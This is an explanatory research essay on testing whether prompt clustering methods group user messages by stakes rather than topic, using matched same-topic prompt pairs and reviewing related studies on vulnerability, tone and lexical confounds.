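# Testing whether prompt clusters track stakes with matched same-topic pairs

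## Why group prompts by situation, and how a grouping is steered

Prompt clustering sorts the messages people send to an AI system into groups by similarity. Researchers use the groups to study more messages than anyone could read, and developers can use them to decide how a system should respond to a whole group. The groups usually follow subjects such as coding, cooking or medicine, but two prompts on one subject can come from very different situations. A biology student writes, "I'm revising for an exam. What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen?" A parent writes, "My four-year-old has just swallowed a lot of ibuprofen. What is the maximum dose?" These prompts share a subject but differ in their stakes, meaning how much the user or others stand to lose if the answer is wrong or if someone acts on it badly.

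Suppose reviewers read the student's prompt and decide that the best reply gives the figure without warnings. That seems right for the student, but the same reply would fail to tell the parent the most important thing, which is to get medical help now. The figure may also mislead the parent, because a small child's limit differs from an adult's. Giving the student the reply meant for the parent would do less harm, but a poison line's phone number alone wouldn't help the student prepare for the exam.

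High-stakes prompts are not rare. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations with Claude, users asked what they personally should do, and it counted medication dosage and infant care among the high-stakes questions. Its classifier left out requests for objective information. The parent's prompt is hard to classify under that rule because it is worded as a request for a fact, but the parent needs the answer to make a decision. The share is much larger under a broader definition. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford laboratory found that in over half of conversations, users gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

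### Judgments attached to contexts

A judgment about one prompt is useful for other prompts only if somebody says which others it covers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) made this step explicit. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer one of three contentious prompts, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Each interview aimed to produce a "values card", a short list of what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Participants then read generated stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

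Every arrow in the graph belongs to a context, a short text string that a language model writes from the original prompt, such as "When advising someone in distress". The arrow means that one value is wiser than another in that context, but not necessarily in others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper on aligning AI and institutions, describes the graph as a set of "context-sensitive value comparisons". To answer a new message, a model writes a context string for the conversation so far, finds matching strings in the graph and retrieves their values. The match can change from turn to turn. In an example from Klingefjord and colleagues, a user starts by asking for advice and then begins to panic, at which point a different value may apply.

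Suppose the string for the student's prompt is "When someone asks about medication doses". Participants have the student in mind and judge plain precision wiser than caution. Later the parent writes in. The model produces the same string, finds the arrow and retrieves plain precision, although nobody judged the parent's case. The error comes from the string, which was too broad, and not from the participants. With separate strings for a student after a textbook fact and for a child who may be in danger, their judgment would have applied only to the student's case.

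Klingefjord and colleagues argue that contexts keep any single value from being pushed too far, since each value applies only within a bounded area. How well this works depends on how well the contexts are drawn. They remark in a footnote that language models already extract contexts well, but give no number there. In their study, participants picked values from a different scenario about as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which the researchers count in the method's favour. This is a merit when the situations are alike, but it also makes a badly drawn context riskier, because people may readily endorse a value that came from a different situation.

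With millions of prompts, we need a method for deciding which ones share a context. Clustering is the obvious choice because it takes little compute, although a moral graph is not itself a clustering of prompts.

### Embeddings, distance and k-means

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds long, that stands for a text. An embedding model produces the list, and its training arranges matters so that texts the model treats as similar get similar numbers. If each list gives the coordinates of a point, then the similarity of two texts becomes a distance between two points. (Many systems compare the angle between the lists instead, which comes to much the same thing here.)

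A cluster is a set of points that an algorithm has put in one group. The most familiar algorithm is k-means, which works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points, often at random.
2. Each point joins the nearest centre.
3. Each centre moves to the average position of the points that joined it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no point changes group.

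The aim is to make the sum of squared distances between points and their centres as small as possible.

Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, works this way on real conversations. A language model extracts an attribute of each conversation, such as its topic, an embedding model turns the attribute into numbers, k-means groups them, and a language model writes a title for each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). On 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, the tool recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence about topics, but questions about stakes call for judgment. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing such figures for judgments about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which the original study did not validate.

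A small invented example shows why k-means tends to miss stakes. Take four prompts, and pretend that an embedding has just two numbers, one for subject and one for stakes. (Real embeddings have no coordinate with such a label.)

| Prompt | General embedding | Steered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Student asks for the ibuprofen limit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Parent asks after a child's overdose | (0, 3) | (0, 8) |
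| Hobbyist asks how car brakes work | (10, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Driver asks as the brakes fail on a hill | (10, 3) | (2, 8) |

With two clusters, grouping the general embeddings by subject gives a sum of squared distances of 9, and grouping them by stakes gives 100. Subject is the better grouping because its sum is much smaller. The general embedding did register stakes, but the difference was too small to decide the grouping. Steering a grouping means making the wanted difference large compared with the others. In the steered column, the sums are 64 for subject and 4 for stakes, so stakes become the better grouping. Embeddings from real models can also register a difference without clustering well by it. In *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026), a simple classifier identified the country of news articles with 94 to 96% accuracy from embeddings that took no account of any instruction,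 yet those embeddings did not cluster well by country.

In the example, if the two centres happen to start at (5, 0) and (5, 3), k-means on the general embeddings stops at once with the prompts grouped by stakes, although that grouping is far worse by the algorithm's own measure. A lucky start can therefore make it look as if the grouping was steered successfully. To avoid this, analysts usually run k-means from many starts and keep the best result.

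### Three ways to steer

All three approaches begin with a criterion, a plain-language instruction such as "group these prompts by what could go wrong for this user". They differ in where they apply it.

The most direct approach is to put the criterion in the embedding model's input, next to the prompt. This only works if the model was trained to use instructions; otherwise the criterion is just more text. Luo and Chatziafratis tested this on customer messages by checking whether a message was closer to one with the same emotion or to one with the same underlying need, depending on the question. On their scale, embeddings score 100 if the question has no effect on them and 200 if they always fit it. Models without instruction training scored 100, while a small version of Qwen3-Embedding, which has such training, scored 190. But when every pair of sentences came with its own instruction, the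 same model's similarity scores had almost no correlation with the right answers. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training teaches a model to shift all the texts of a task together rather than pick out the words relevant to the question. If they are right, success with emotion is weak evidence of success with a criterion as unusual as stakes. Their own method, which needs no further training, weights each word in the embedding by the attention a language model gives it when processing the text with the question. This raised one older model's score from 100 to about 158. Another recent method, *CIM-Embed* (2026), trains the model on example groups so that standard clustering can regroup the same items under each instruction.

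A second approach has a language model answer the criterion as a question about each prompt, and then embeds the answer. *Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I love cats" and "I love dogs", which get the same answer to "Do they love animals?" but different answers to "What animals do they love?" Anthropic Insights uses this approach when a researcher writes the question. Asked what could go wrong, Claude might answer "a lost exam mark" for the student and "serious harm to a child" for the parent, and those answers should lie well apart. One advantage is that an analyst with access to the answers can read them to see where a grouping came from. One weakness is that a model required to answer will always find something. Anthropic cautions that a question which presumes a problem in every conversation will make problems look more frequent and serious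 than they are, and advises offering an explicit "nothing notable" option. Without one, the student's prompt may get a warning about overdose and land beside the parent's. Chance differences in how Claude phrases its answers can also split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data will give different clusters. Topic can still influence the clusters too, because an answer that mentions ibuprofen is partly about ibuprofen.

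Language models can also group texts more or less directly, by proposing cluster descriptions that fit the criterion and then assigning each text to one, as in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023). This does not require distances between embeddings. *ClusterFusion* (2025), a hybrid that still uses embeddings as a guide, is based on the observation that clustering is underspecified until someone states what the user wants to know. Supplying domain knowledge and preferences in the prompt raised its accuracy on one specialised dataset from 53.8 to 66.0. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) divides the work among several cooperating agents, each given an optional description of the desired grouping. Across seven public benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier method by 47% on the mean adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings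 and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. This is a large gain in matching the benchmarks' own labels, but it does not show how well the method follows a criterion about stakes. Readable descriptions can also mislead, because a cluster titled "users facing serious medical risk" looks like a success even if it contains every prompt about ibuprofen, including the student's.

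### The inference to be tested

So plausible cluster titles are only weak evidence, whichever approach produced them. The goal is to show that the clusters track stakes, and that they do so because the criterion specified stakes. No published study appears to have tested the whole argument for this, though several have tested parts of it or run similar tests on other attributes. The argument needs six premises.

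1. **The pairs differ only in stakes.** A contrast pair consists of two prompts on one subject with different stakes. The ibuprofen prompts are a poor pair by this standard, since only the parent's mentions a child and a recent event, and either detail could push the two apart.
2. **The clusters separate contrast pairs more than they separate paraphrase pairs.** A paraphrase pair has the same subject and the same stakes in different words. Clusters that scatter prompts according to phrasing will split plenty of contrast pairs, but they will split the paraphrases too.
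3. **High-stakes prompts on different subjects come together.** The parent and the driver on the hill should tend to share a cluster. If they never do, the method may only be cutting each subject into smaller pieces.
4. **The effect depends on the criterion.** When the criterion asks for subject instead, the student and the parent should fall back into one cluster. If they stay apart, the instruction was probably not what separated them.
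5. **People draw the same lines.** Readers who see the prompts but not the clusters should put the boundary between situations in roughly the same places. Otherwise the clusters may follow some regularity that has little to do with what users stand to lose.
6. **Rewording the criterion leaves the lines in place.** "What could go wrong for this user" and "what harm this person might face" ask for nearly the same thing. If the parent's prompt changes company when one replaces the other, the grouping owes more to the phrasing than to the stakes.

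## What counts as stakes: the decision, the risk and the user's vulnerability

Researchers define stakes differently, and the definition affects whether two prompts count as differing only in stakes. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study behind the figure for consequential work, used a language model to judge each task by how hard its outcome is to undo, who will see it and how much damage an error would do. These criteria suit contracts and software releases. But the model's instructions set aside "pure Q&A with no deliverable" as having no clear stakes, which probably covers the parent's question about ibuprofen. On the study's scale from 0 to 3, conversations about personal health and lifestyle averaged 1.19, slightly below creative content at 1.25.

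*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) defines content as high-stakes when it carries institutional or professional authority and a defined audience will rely on it as vetted. A hospital leaflet would qualify, but the parent's private question probably wouldn't, so a clustering that put the parent among the most serious cases might look wrong by either criterion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) comes closer to the parent's case, since its factors include emotional vulnerability and dependence on the answer for a critical decision.

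### Three things that can change

For personal advice, it helps to separate the decision, the risk and the user's vulnerability. The decision is what the user is choosing or about to do. The risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, for an ordinary person who makes that decision based on a wrong answer or acts badly on a right one. Vulnerability is whatever makes the same advice more dangerous for this user than for others. Risk is defined for an ordinary person because otherwise it would include vulnerability, and nobody could vary one without the other.

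These invented prompts share a subject, and each of the last three changes one thing from the starting point:

| What changes | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Starting point | "I have a steady job and good savings. Should I lend £1,000 to my friend's café, which is doing well?" |
| Decision | "I have a steady job and good savings. Should I buy a £1,000 share in my friend's café, which is doing well?" |
| Risk | "I have a steady job and good savings. Should I lend £1,000 to my friend's café, which is nearly bankrupt?" |
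| Vulnerability | "I've lost my job and £1,000 is all I have. Should I lend it to my friend's café, which is doing well?" |

Suppose a café that is doing well has a 5% chance of failing, a struggling one has a 50% chance, and failure wipes out the full £1,000 whether it was a loan or a share. The expected loss is then £500 in the risk row and £50 in every other row, including the vulnerability row, where the £1,000 may be next month's rent.

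Changing the decision can therefore leave the amount at stake unchanged. Clusters steered by "how much could this person lose?" should keep the loan and the share together, while clusters steered by "what is this person deciding?" should separate them, and the looming bankruptcy should not affect the grouping. Saying only that clusters should follow stakes doesn't settle which result would count as success.

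*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) varied such properties one at a time, though in a different setting. It tested AI agents, which act through software tools, and changed one of six properties of a scenario while holding the rest as steady as possible. In one example, the request to shut down a computer at midnight stays the same, but the computer runs an intensive-care monitor instead of a video editor. Some of the six properties bear on severity (how harmful the action is, how many it affects, whether anyone can undo it), one bears on likelihood (whether anyone can stop the action in time), and one is the susceptibility of whoever is affected. Removing the chance to review an action beforehand made agents act unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had handled safely.

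### Tone, urgency and intent

The café prompts show that stakes differ from subject. Emotional tone is harder to tell apart from stakes, because frightened people often have good reason to be afraid. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions to sound more colourful or more anxious while trying to keep the medical content. Physicians and five language models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The colourful versions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

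A rewrite might have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers also measured accuracy on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Across changes of tone and gender, accuracy on these cases still fell by 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, if a language model answers the criterion for each prompt and makes this mistake, the clusters will sort people by how worried they sound.

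Stakes depend on what happens if the reply is late or wrong, while urgent wording shows how soon the user wants a reply. A student who needs a synonym "RIGHT NOW" has little to lose, but someone who mentions in passing that their chest has felt tight since lunch may have very little time to get help.

Harmful intent is also distinct from high stakes. The parent facing a possible poisoning intends no harm, while someone who wants to spoil a colleague's birthday surprise intends only a little, so a filter for malicious requests would be a poor way to find high-stakes prompts. Shang and colleagues used only scenarios in which the danger arises without anyone intending it. Intent does affect stakes when it makes serious harm to others more likely, since their losses count too.

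### Four hard cases

A user writes, "I'm planning to take my whole pension as a lump sum on Friday to pay off my car. Is that sensible?" Nothing in the wording suggests alarm, but the stakes are high because the user may be unable to put the money back, and the loss could last for decades.

If a user writes, "HELP!!! Our table fell through and six people arrive in TEN MINUTES, where do we eat???", the worst result is probably a bad dinner, so the stakes are low. They would rise if the user added that one guest has a severe nut allergy, even if the capitals and exclamation marks stayed the same.

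A prompt can involve a more serious decision than the one the user asks about, as in "Hit my head yesterday and now I'm seeing two of everything, so at least I get double the beer. Which lager goes with curry?" A wrong answer about lager would do no harm, so the stakes would be trivial if that were the only decision. But the user is also, in effect, deciding not to see a doctor about double vision after a head injury. Stakes therefore depend on the situation the prompt describes, including decisions the user hasn't noticed. An embedding that mostly captures topic may well group this prompt with other questions about beer.

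"My mum is 82 and takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen for her back?" The person typing is in no danger. Warfarin is a blood thinner, though, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so the vulnerability that counts is the mother's. Such questions are a small but real share of use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied conversations that ChatGPT users in four countries had donated. Among women's health conversations, about 6% in Brazil, 9% in Pakistan and 11% in Nigeria concerned a dependent, against 1 to 4% of men's. (In India it was 3% for both.)

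"What could go wrong for this user or anyone affected?" is a safer wording of the criterion than "What could go wrong for this user?" Read literally, the narrower question leaves out the mother, and also the four-year-old in the ibuprofen example.

### The same advice for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a user's vulnerability matters separately from the question. It tests how much the safety rating of a piece of advice changes when the rater knows who will receive it, and whether the difference goes away if users say more about themselves.

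The researchers wrote 48 questions that people in any circumstances might ask. They modelled the questions on Reddit posts, with six on each of eight themes such as debt, buying a home, dieting and drinking. People with postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each theme. Each profile had 14 details, such as age, income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse. The researchers kept three profiles at each level.

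GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. Another model, OpenAI's o3, acted as judge and rated the answers both for a generic user and for each particular client. It scored the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, then gave an overall rating from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). These are the average overall ratings:

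| Advice | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

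Within each row, the answers stay the same and only the judge's knowledge of the recipient changes. For highly vulnerable users, the ratings fall from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). One of these users is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how someone can lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. This is ordinary advice for most people, but it could trigger a relapse in her. The answer cautions about disordered eating only at the end.

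The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The instructions allowed the judge, o3, to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add a point for users with strong resources. The added point may fully explain the higher ratings for low-vulnerability users. Ratings for highly vulnerable users drop by about 1.8 to 2.2 points, so a drop of around a point would remain even if o3 had subtracted the point every time. Nobody checked o3's ratings against experts' ratings.

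In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts by either how relevant professionals considered them or how likely ordinary users said they were to mention them. The two methods mostly selected the same facts, and their results did not differ significantly. With five facts, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users fell from 2.2 points to 1.4 for Claude's health advice, and from 1.9 to 0.7 for Gemini's financial advice. The gap narrowed for every model in both fields but did not close for any of them.

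The one-point allowance matters more here because it is larger than the remaining gap in finance and could account for all of it. The remaining gaps in health are 1.3 to 1.4 points, so the health results are better evidence that five facts are not enough.

### Stakes the text leaves out

The 17-year-old's question doesn't mention anorexia. If a healthy adult typed the same words, any clustering criterion could separate the two prompts only by chance. A test that gives the clustering method only the prompt therefore can't measure whether the method detects stakes that depend on unstated circumstances. Missing those stakes shouldn't count against a method, and passing the test isn't evidence that it could find them.

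This limit affects many real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same seven-point scale to 15,555 health conversations, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. In 5,657 of them, the user had revealed something relevant in earlier conversations. About a quarter of those rated low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk when the judge was also given the earlier disclosures. Ratings for fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country. Anyone who inferred stakes from the topic would have badly misjudged the fitness conversations. The conversations studied were riskier than average to begin with, and the ratings come from a model rather than observed harm, so the figures don't carry over to all health questions.

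In those cases the missing facts were written in another conversation. Clustering users' whole histories could take them into account, but it would reduce privacy. Assistants could also ask for such facts, but they rarely do. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions with images, where a hidden user profile made ordinary advice risky. The models answered directly 86 to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information.

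Some vulnerability does show in the text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. That count would miss vulnerable users who said nothing about their circumstances. For a test of clusters, it seems best to label only the stakes a careful reader could infer from the prompt. The weight-loss question would then count as low-stakes for most people, with a note that for a few the answer depends on facts they haven't given.

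### Cutting a scale into clusters

Likelihood times severity gives a number, so stakes come in degrees, whereas clustering produces groups. Suppose seven prompts have stakes of 1 to 7, and k-means has to form two clusters from those numbers alone. Cutting between 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5 works equally well, with a sum of squared distances of 7 in each case. Both cuts separate two prompts whose stakes differ by 1, while keeping the prompts at 1 and 3 together.

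The cut also depends on which prompts are common. Suppose there are a hundred prompts at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and one at each level from 3 to 7. The best cut now falls between 1 and 2, with a sum of squared distances of 52.9, against 57.2 for a cut between 3 and 4. This puts the most dangerous prompt in a cluster with a hundred nearly trivial ones. The result is correct for k-means, which places the boundary where it makes the groups most compact, but that may not be where the danger starts.

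Even with fixed levels, adjacent levels are easy to confuse. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a test on medical cases with four labels: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. Models often labelled urgent cases as emergencies, with error rates between 54% and 95%. Unordered clusters make it harder to judge how serious such errors are, because mixing urgent cases with emergencies counts the same as mixing routine cases with emergencies.

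Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides the difference between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one. A certain loss of £100 and a 1% chance of losing £10,000 have the same expected cost, but a user facing the second may need a warning that would be pointless for a user facing the first.

Categories can still be useful because a developer has to choose between different kinds of reply, such as a plain figure or "get medical help now". Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge the users' earlier disclosures, the mean rating fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, but the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. They counted ratings of 3 or below as high-risk, a cutoff they call "our convention". Shao and colleagues report both four ordered tiers and an average for each field of work.

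Researchers can do the same when testing clusters by having people rate each prompt on an ordered scale before clustering and keeping the ratings afterwards. They can then see whether a method has merged two neighbouring levels or grouped a trivial question with one about a life-threatening situation.

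## What makes two prompts a matched pair

The two prompts in a matched pair should differ only in stakes. A perfect match is impossible, because the prompts must differ in at least one word, and every word has its own associations. In practice, any other difference should be too small to explain why a clustering method separates them.

Matching the subject matters most, because ordinary clustering already groups prompts by subject. If one prompt is about ibuprofen and the other about gardening, almost any method will separate them under almost any criterion. Length matters because longer prompts usually contain more facts, so a language model has more to find when the criterion is what could go wrong. The form of the request can also affect the result. On Shao and colleagues' scale, for example, asking for a written document instead of an answer could raise a prompt's rating even if the user's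 situation stayed the same.

Tone is hard to separate from stakes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose between a gamble and a sure payment. They rewrote the introduction to the choice in 18 other tones, trying to keep the information the same. But the sports-commentary version adds that "a lot rides on getting this read right", which the original doesn't say, so it raises the stakes as well as changing the tone.

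Vocabulary needs its own check because some words correlate with stakes. If "emergency" appears mostly in high-stakes prompts, a method can sort by that word and ignore the user's situation. Language models rely on such cues. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a study of child safety, added a line to each request stating that the user was a teenager. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, still behaved worse when the request contained no warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar".

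### Where the idea comes from

Researchers developed pairs like these to catch models that gave right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and positive into negative, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of other original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the revised ones. Simple classifiers had learned to use accidental clues, such as mentions of a film's genre. The revisions reversed the verdict but mostly kept these mentions, so genre no longer predicted the verdict in the combined set. In the same way, if "ibuprofen" appears equally often in high- and low-stakes prompts, the word can't help predict the stakes.

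People told to change as little as possible still have a lot of choice in what they edit. When two workers edited the same review, their edits overlapped by only 25.5% on average. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest, which is a reason to keep prompts short.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to ten datasets, building on minimally contrasting examples that Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011. A contrast set is a group of texts very close to an original, usually with a different right answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. Because the edits are small, accidental features of the original stay in place and can't explain why the right answer changed. The models of the time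 did much worse on these sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Gardner and colleagues advise that people who understand the distinction should write the edits without watching a model's output, so that the set doesn't come to reflect that model's quirks. The same applies to clusters, because anyone who keeps rewriting a pair until the clusters separate it is no longer testing them. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can only provide negative evidence. A failure shows that a model's boundary is in the wrong place, but a pass doesn't show that the boundary is right everywhere, since nobody can write every nearby text.

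Research on writing style offers the closest precedent for holding the subject fixed. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained models to decide which of two Reddit posts had the same author as a third. The post by a different author came from a random discussion, the same forum or the same conversation. Models trained with random posts were right 77 to 78% of the time when tested with random posts, but only 59% of the time when the different author's post came from the same conversation. Guessing would give 50%, so much of their apparent skill at recognising style came from recognising topic. A survey of the field, *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), also explains that topic alone separates different authors' texts when they come from unrelated discussions. Models trained with same-conversation posts scored 68% on the same-conversation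 test.

This control made a difference in topic a clue that two posts had the *same* author, because the wrong answer always came from the same conversation as the third post, while the right answer did so only about 27% of the time. In a test of stakes, paraphrase pairs must therefore share a subject as closely as contrast pairs do. Otherwise subject could still affect the comparison between the two kinds of pair.

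### Inserting a sentence

Adding one sentence to an otherwise identical prompt gives the tightest control. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of winning 20. They inserted one of 30 sentences at a fixed point between the introduction and the options. Some sentences were about stakes, for example calling this "the round that counts" or a "throwaway round". Others were controls with no bearing on the choice, such as "It is a Tuesday." Because every sentence went in the same place, its position couldn't explain a difference between two versions.

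Results for Claude Opus 5 show why the controls are necessary. The researchers estimated what sure payment the model treated as equal to the gamble. Across the inserted sentences of all kinds, this amount varied by up to 0.91 tokens, even after they left out the most variable fifth of the versions. But it also varied by up to 0.86 tokens when they only reworded or rearranged the prompt. Without controls, it would be easy to mistake ordinary sensitivity to wording for a response to stakes. (Three other leading models hardly moved in either case.)

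The typical flaw of this method is an added sentence that describes the stakes directly instead of giving a fact that implies them. If a clustering method responds to "These Tokens are extremely important", it may only have matched the word "important" to the criterion. "My kidneys are weak" is a better addition to a question about ibuprofen, with "My feet are flat" as its low-stakes counterpart. Controls should also be about as long as the sentences they replace. In this study, the controls ranged from four words to a paragraph of about 70 words on how rocks form.

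Kempermann and colleagues avoided the length problem by adding the same number of facts for users of low, medium and high vulnerability. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* repeated its test with six other descriptions of the user, from "child" to "sophomore in high school", and found the same pattern each time. This makes the result much more convincing, because it doesn't depend on one particular sentence.

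### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can rewrite the whole prompt, which usually gives more natural pairs. It can also write thousands of prompts in a few hours, whereas the workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study needed about five minutes per review and earned $10,778 in total.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the right answer, because a model would usually need to be able to do the task already. Models can now write such edits, but the test then depends on how the model that writes them interprets stakes. If the same model later judges each prompt against the criterion, good separation may partly reflect consistency between its edits and its judgments.

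Rewriting a prompt tends to change too much. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately allowed larger edits because they found minimal ones simplistic. Their rewrites were more varied and, in some settings, were better training data for sentiment classifiers than hand-made edits. But larger edits can spoil a test, because every extra change is another possible reason for two prompts to land in different clusters.

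### Finding pairs in real conversations

Natural pairs consist of prompts that real users wrote, so nobody has to invent the wording, but they are hard to find. Wegmann and colleagues could use a shared Reddit conversation as a rough sign of a shared topic. Prompts to an assistant come from separate conversations, so someone has to look for users who asked nearly the same thing in different circumstances.

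Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's method for profiling users could help find matched pairs. A model extracted lasting facts relevant to health from each user's messages, such as chronic conditions, family situation and finances. A researcher could then look for two people who asked the same question about ibuprofen, only one of whom has kidney disease. The extraction left out one-off events, though, so it would miss a child who had just swallowed too many tablets. The researcher would also have to check that the important fact appears in the prompt itself.

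Natural pairs typically differ in ways nobody notices. A user with kidney disease, for example, may also be older, write more formally and mention other medicines. Real high-stakes prompts probably sound urgent more often than low-stakes ones, so a pair with the same calm tone isn't typical of real use. Such pairs can show that a method works without the usual cues, but not how often it works on ordinary prompts.

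For these reasons, short handwritten pairs seem best for the core of the test. Model-written pairs can then add more examples, and natural pairs can show whether the result holds outside invented text.

### A case study in confounds

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, describes a public set of about 8,000 prompts written in pairs, and the set's flaws. The researchers wanted to train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes prompts, it relied too much on particular words to convey the difference.

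They therefore had GPT-4o write situations first. Each high-stakes situation had a low-stakes partner with the same general topic, the same kinds of people and a similar length. GPT-4o then wrote one prompt for each situation, with instructions to make the two as similar as the situations allowed. Both prompts in a pair followed the same instructions about tone, language, length and style. These instructions varied from pair to pair so that an angry tone or a long prompt, for example, would not be a sign of high stakes. The tones were casual, overly polite, angry and vulnerable; the languages were English, French, German and Hindi; and the lengths ranged from about 20 to 200 words.

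GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every prompt from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers removed prompts rated 4 to 7 and those where its confidence was below 8. This made the labels clearer, but it also made the task easier because the borderline prompts were removed.

Finally, they used a classifier that counts words and ignores their order to find words that gave away the stakes, and removed the most predictive ones. Such a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, compared with about 50% for guessing. That figure may be slightly too high if the researchers fitted and scored the classifier on the same prompts, but word choice was clearly still a strong predictor. "Crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" were among the best predictors of high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" among the best predictors of low stakes. "Whiskers" has nothing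 to do with tone or urgency. Presumably the low-stakes prompts were more often about cats, so the classifier could predict stakes partly from topic.

The two prompts in the published example share a domain but not a subject. Both situations are about the environment and involve a teacher and students. In the high-stakes one, a class discovers that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea. In the low-stakes one, students are losing interest in a school compost project. The prompts are similar in length (49 and 42 words), both sound anxious, and both ask two questions. But one is about stopping pollution and the other is about motivating students, so general-purpose clustering would probably separate them without any instruction about stakes. The words "desperate", "irreversible" and "immediate" also appear only in the high-stakes prompt.

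Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused these data and show another pair, in which one user asks about the risk of a dam failing and the other asks for help designing a park. They describe the pair as matched "at the situation level, not the text level", but it doesn't seem matched even at that level, since inspecting a dam and planning a park are different situations. The dam prompt also contains the words "Lives are at stake". Their deception pairs are matched much more closely, because the assistant's statement is identical and only the instruction to be honest or deceptive changes.

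Loose matching was less of a problem for the original project than it would be for a test of clusters. A detector can be useful even if it relies partly on topic to find high-stakes prompts, but a test of whether clusters track stakes has to rule out topic as the explanation.

### How the results carried over to real text

The 88.9% figure shows that the probes could have relied on words, but not that they did. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on prompts with one tone, length, language or style, tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. On text from other sources, the probes also did far better than a word-based classifier trained on the same prompts. So the probes had learned more than vocabulary, but neither result rules out that they also relied partly on topic.

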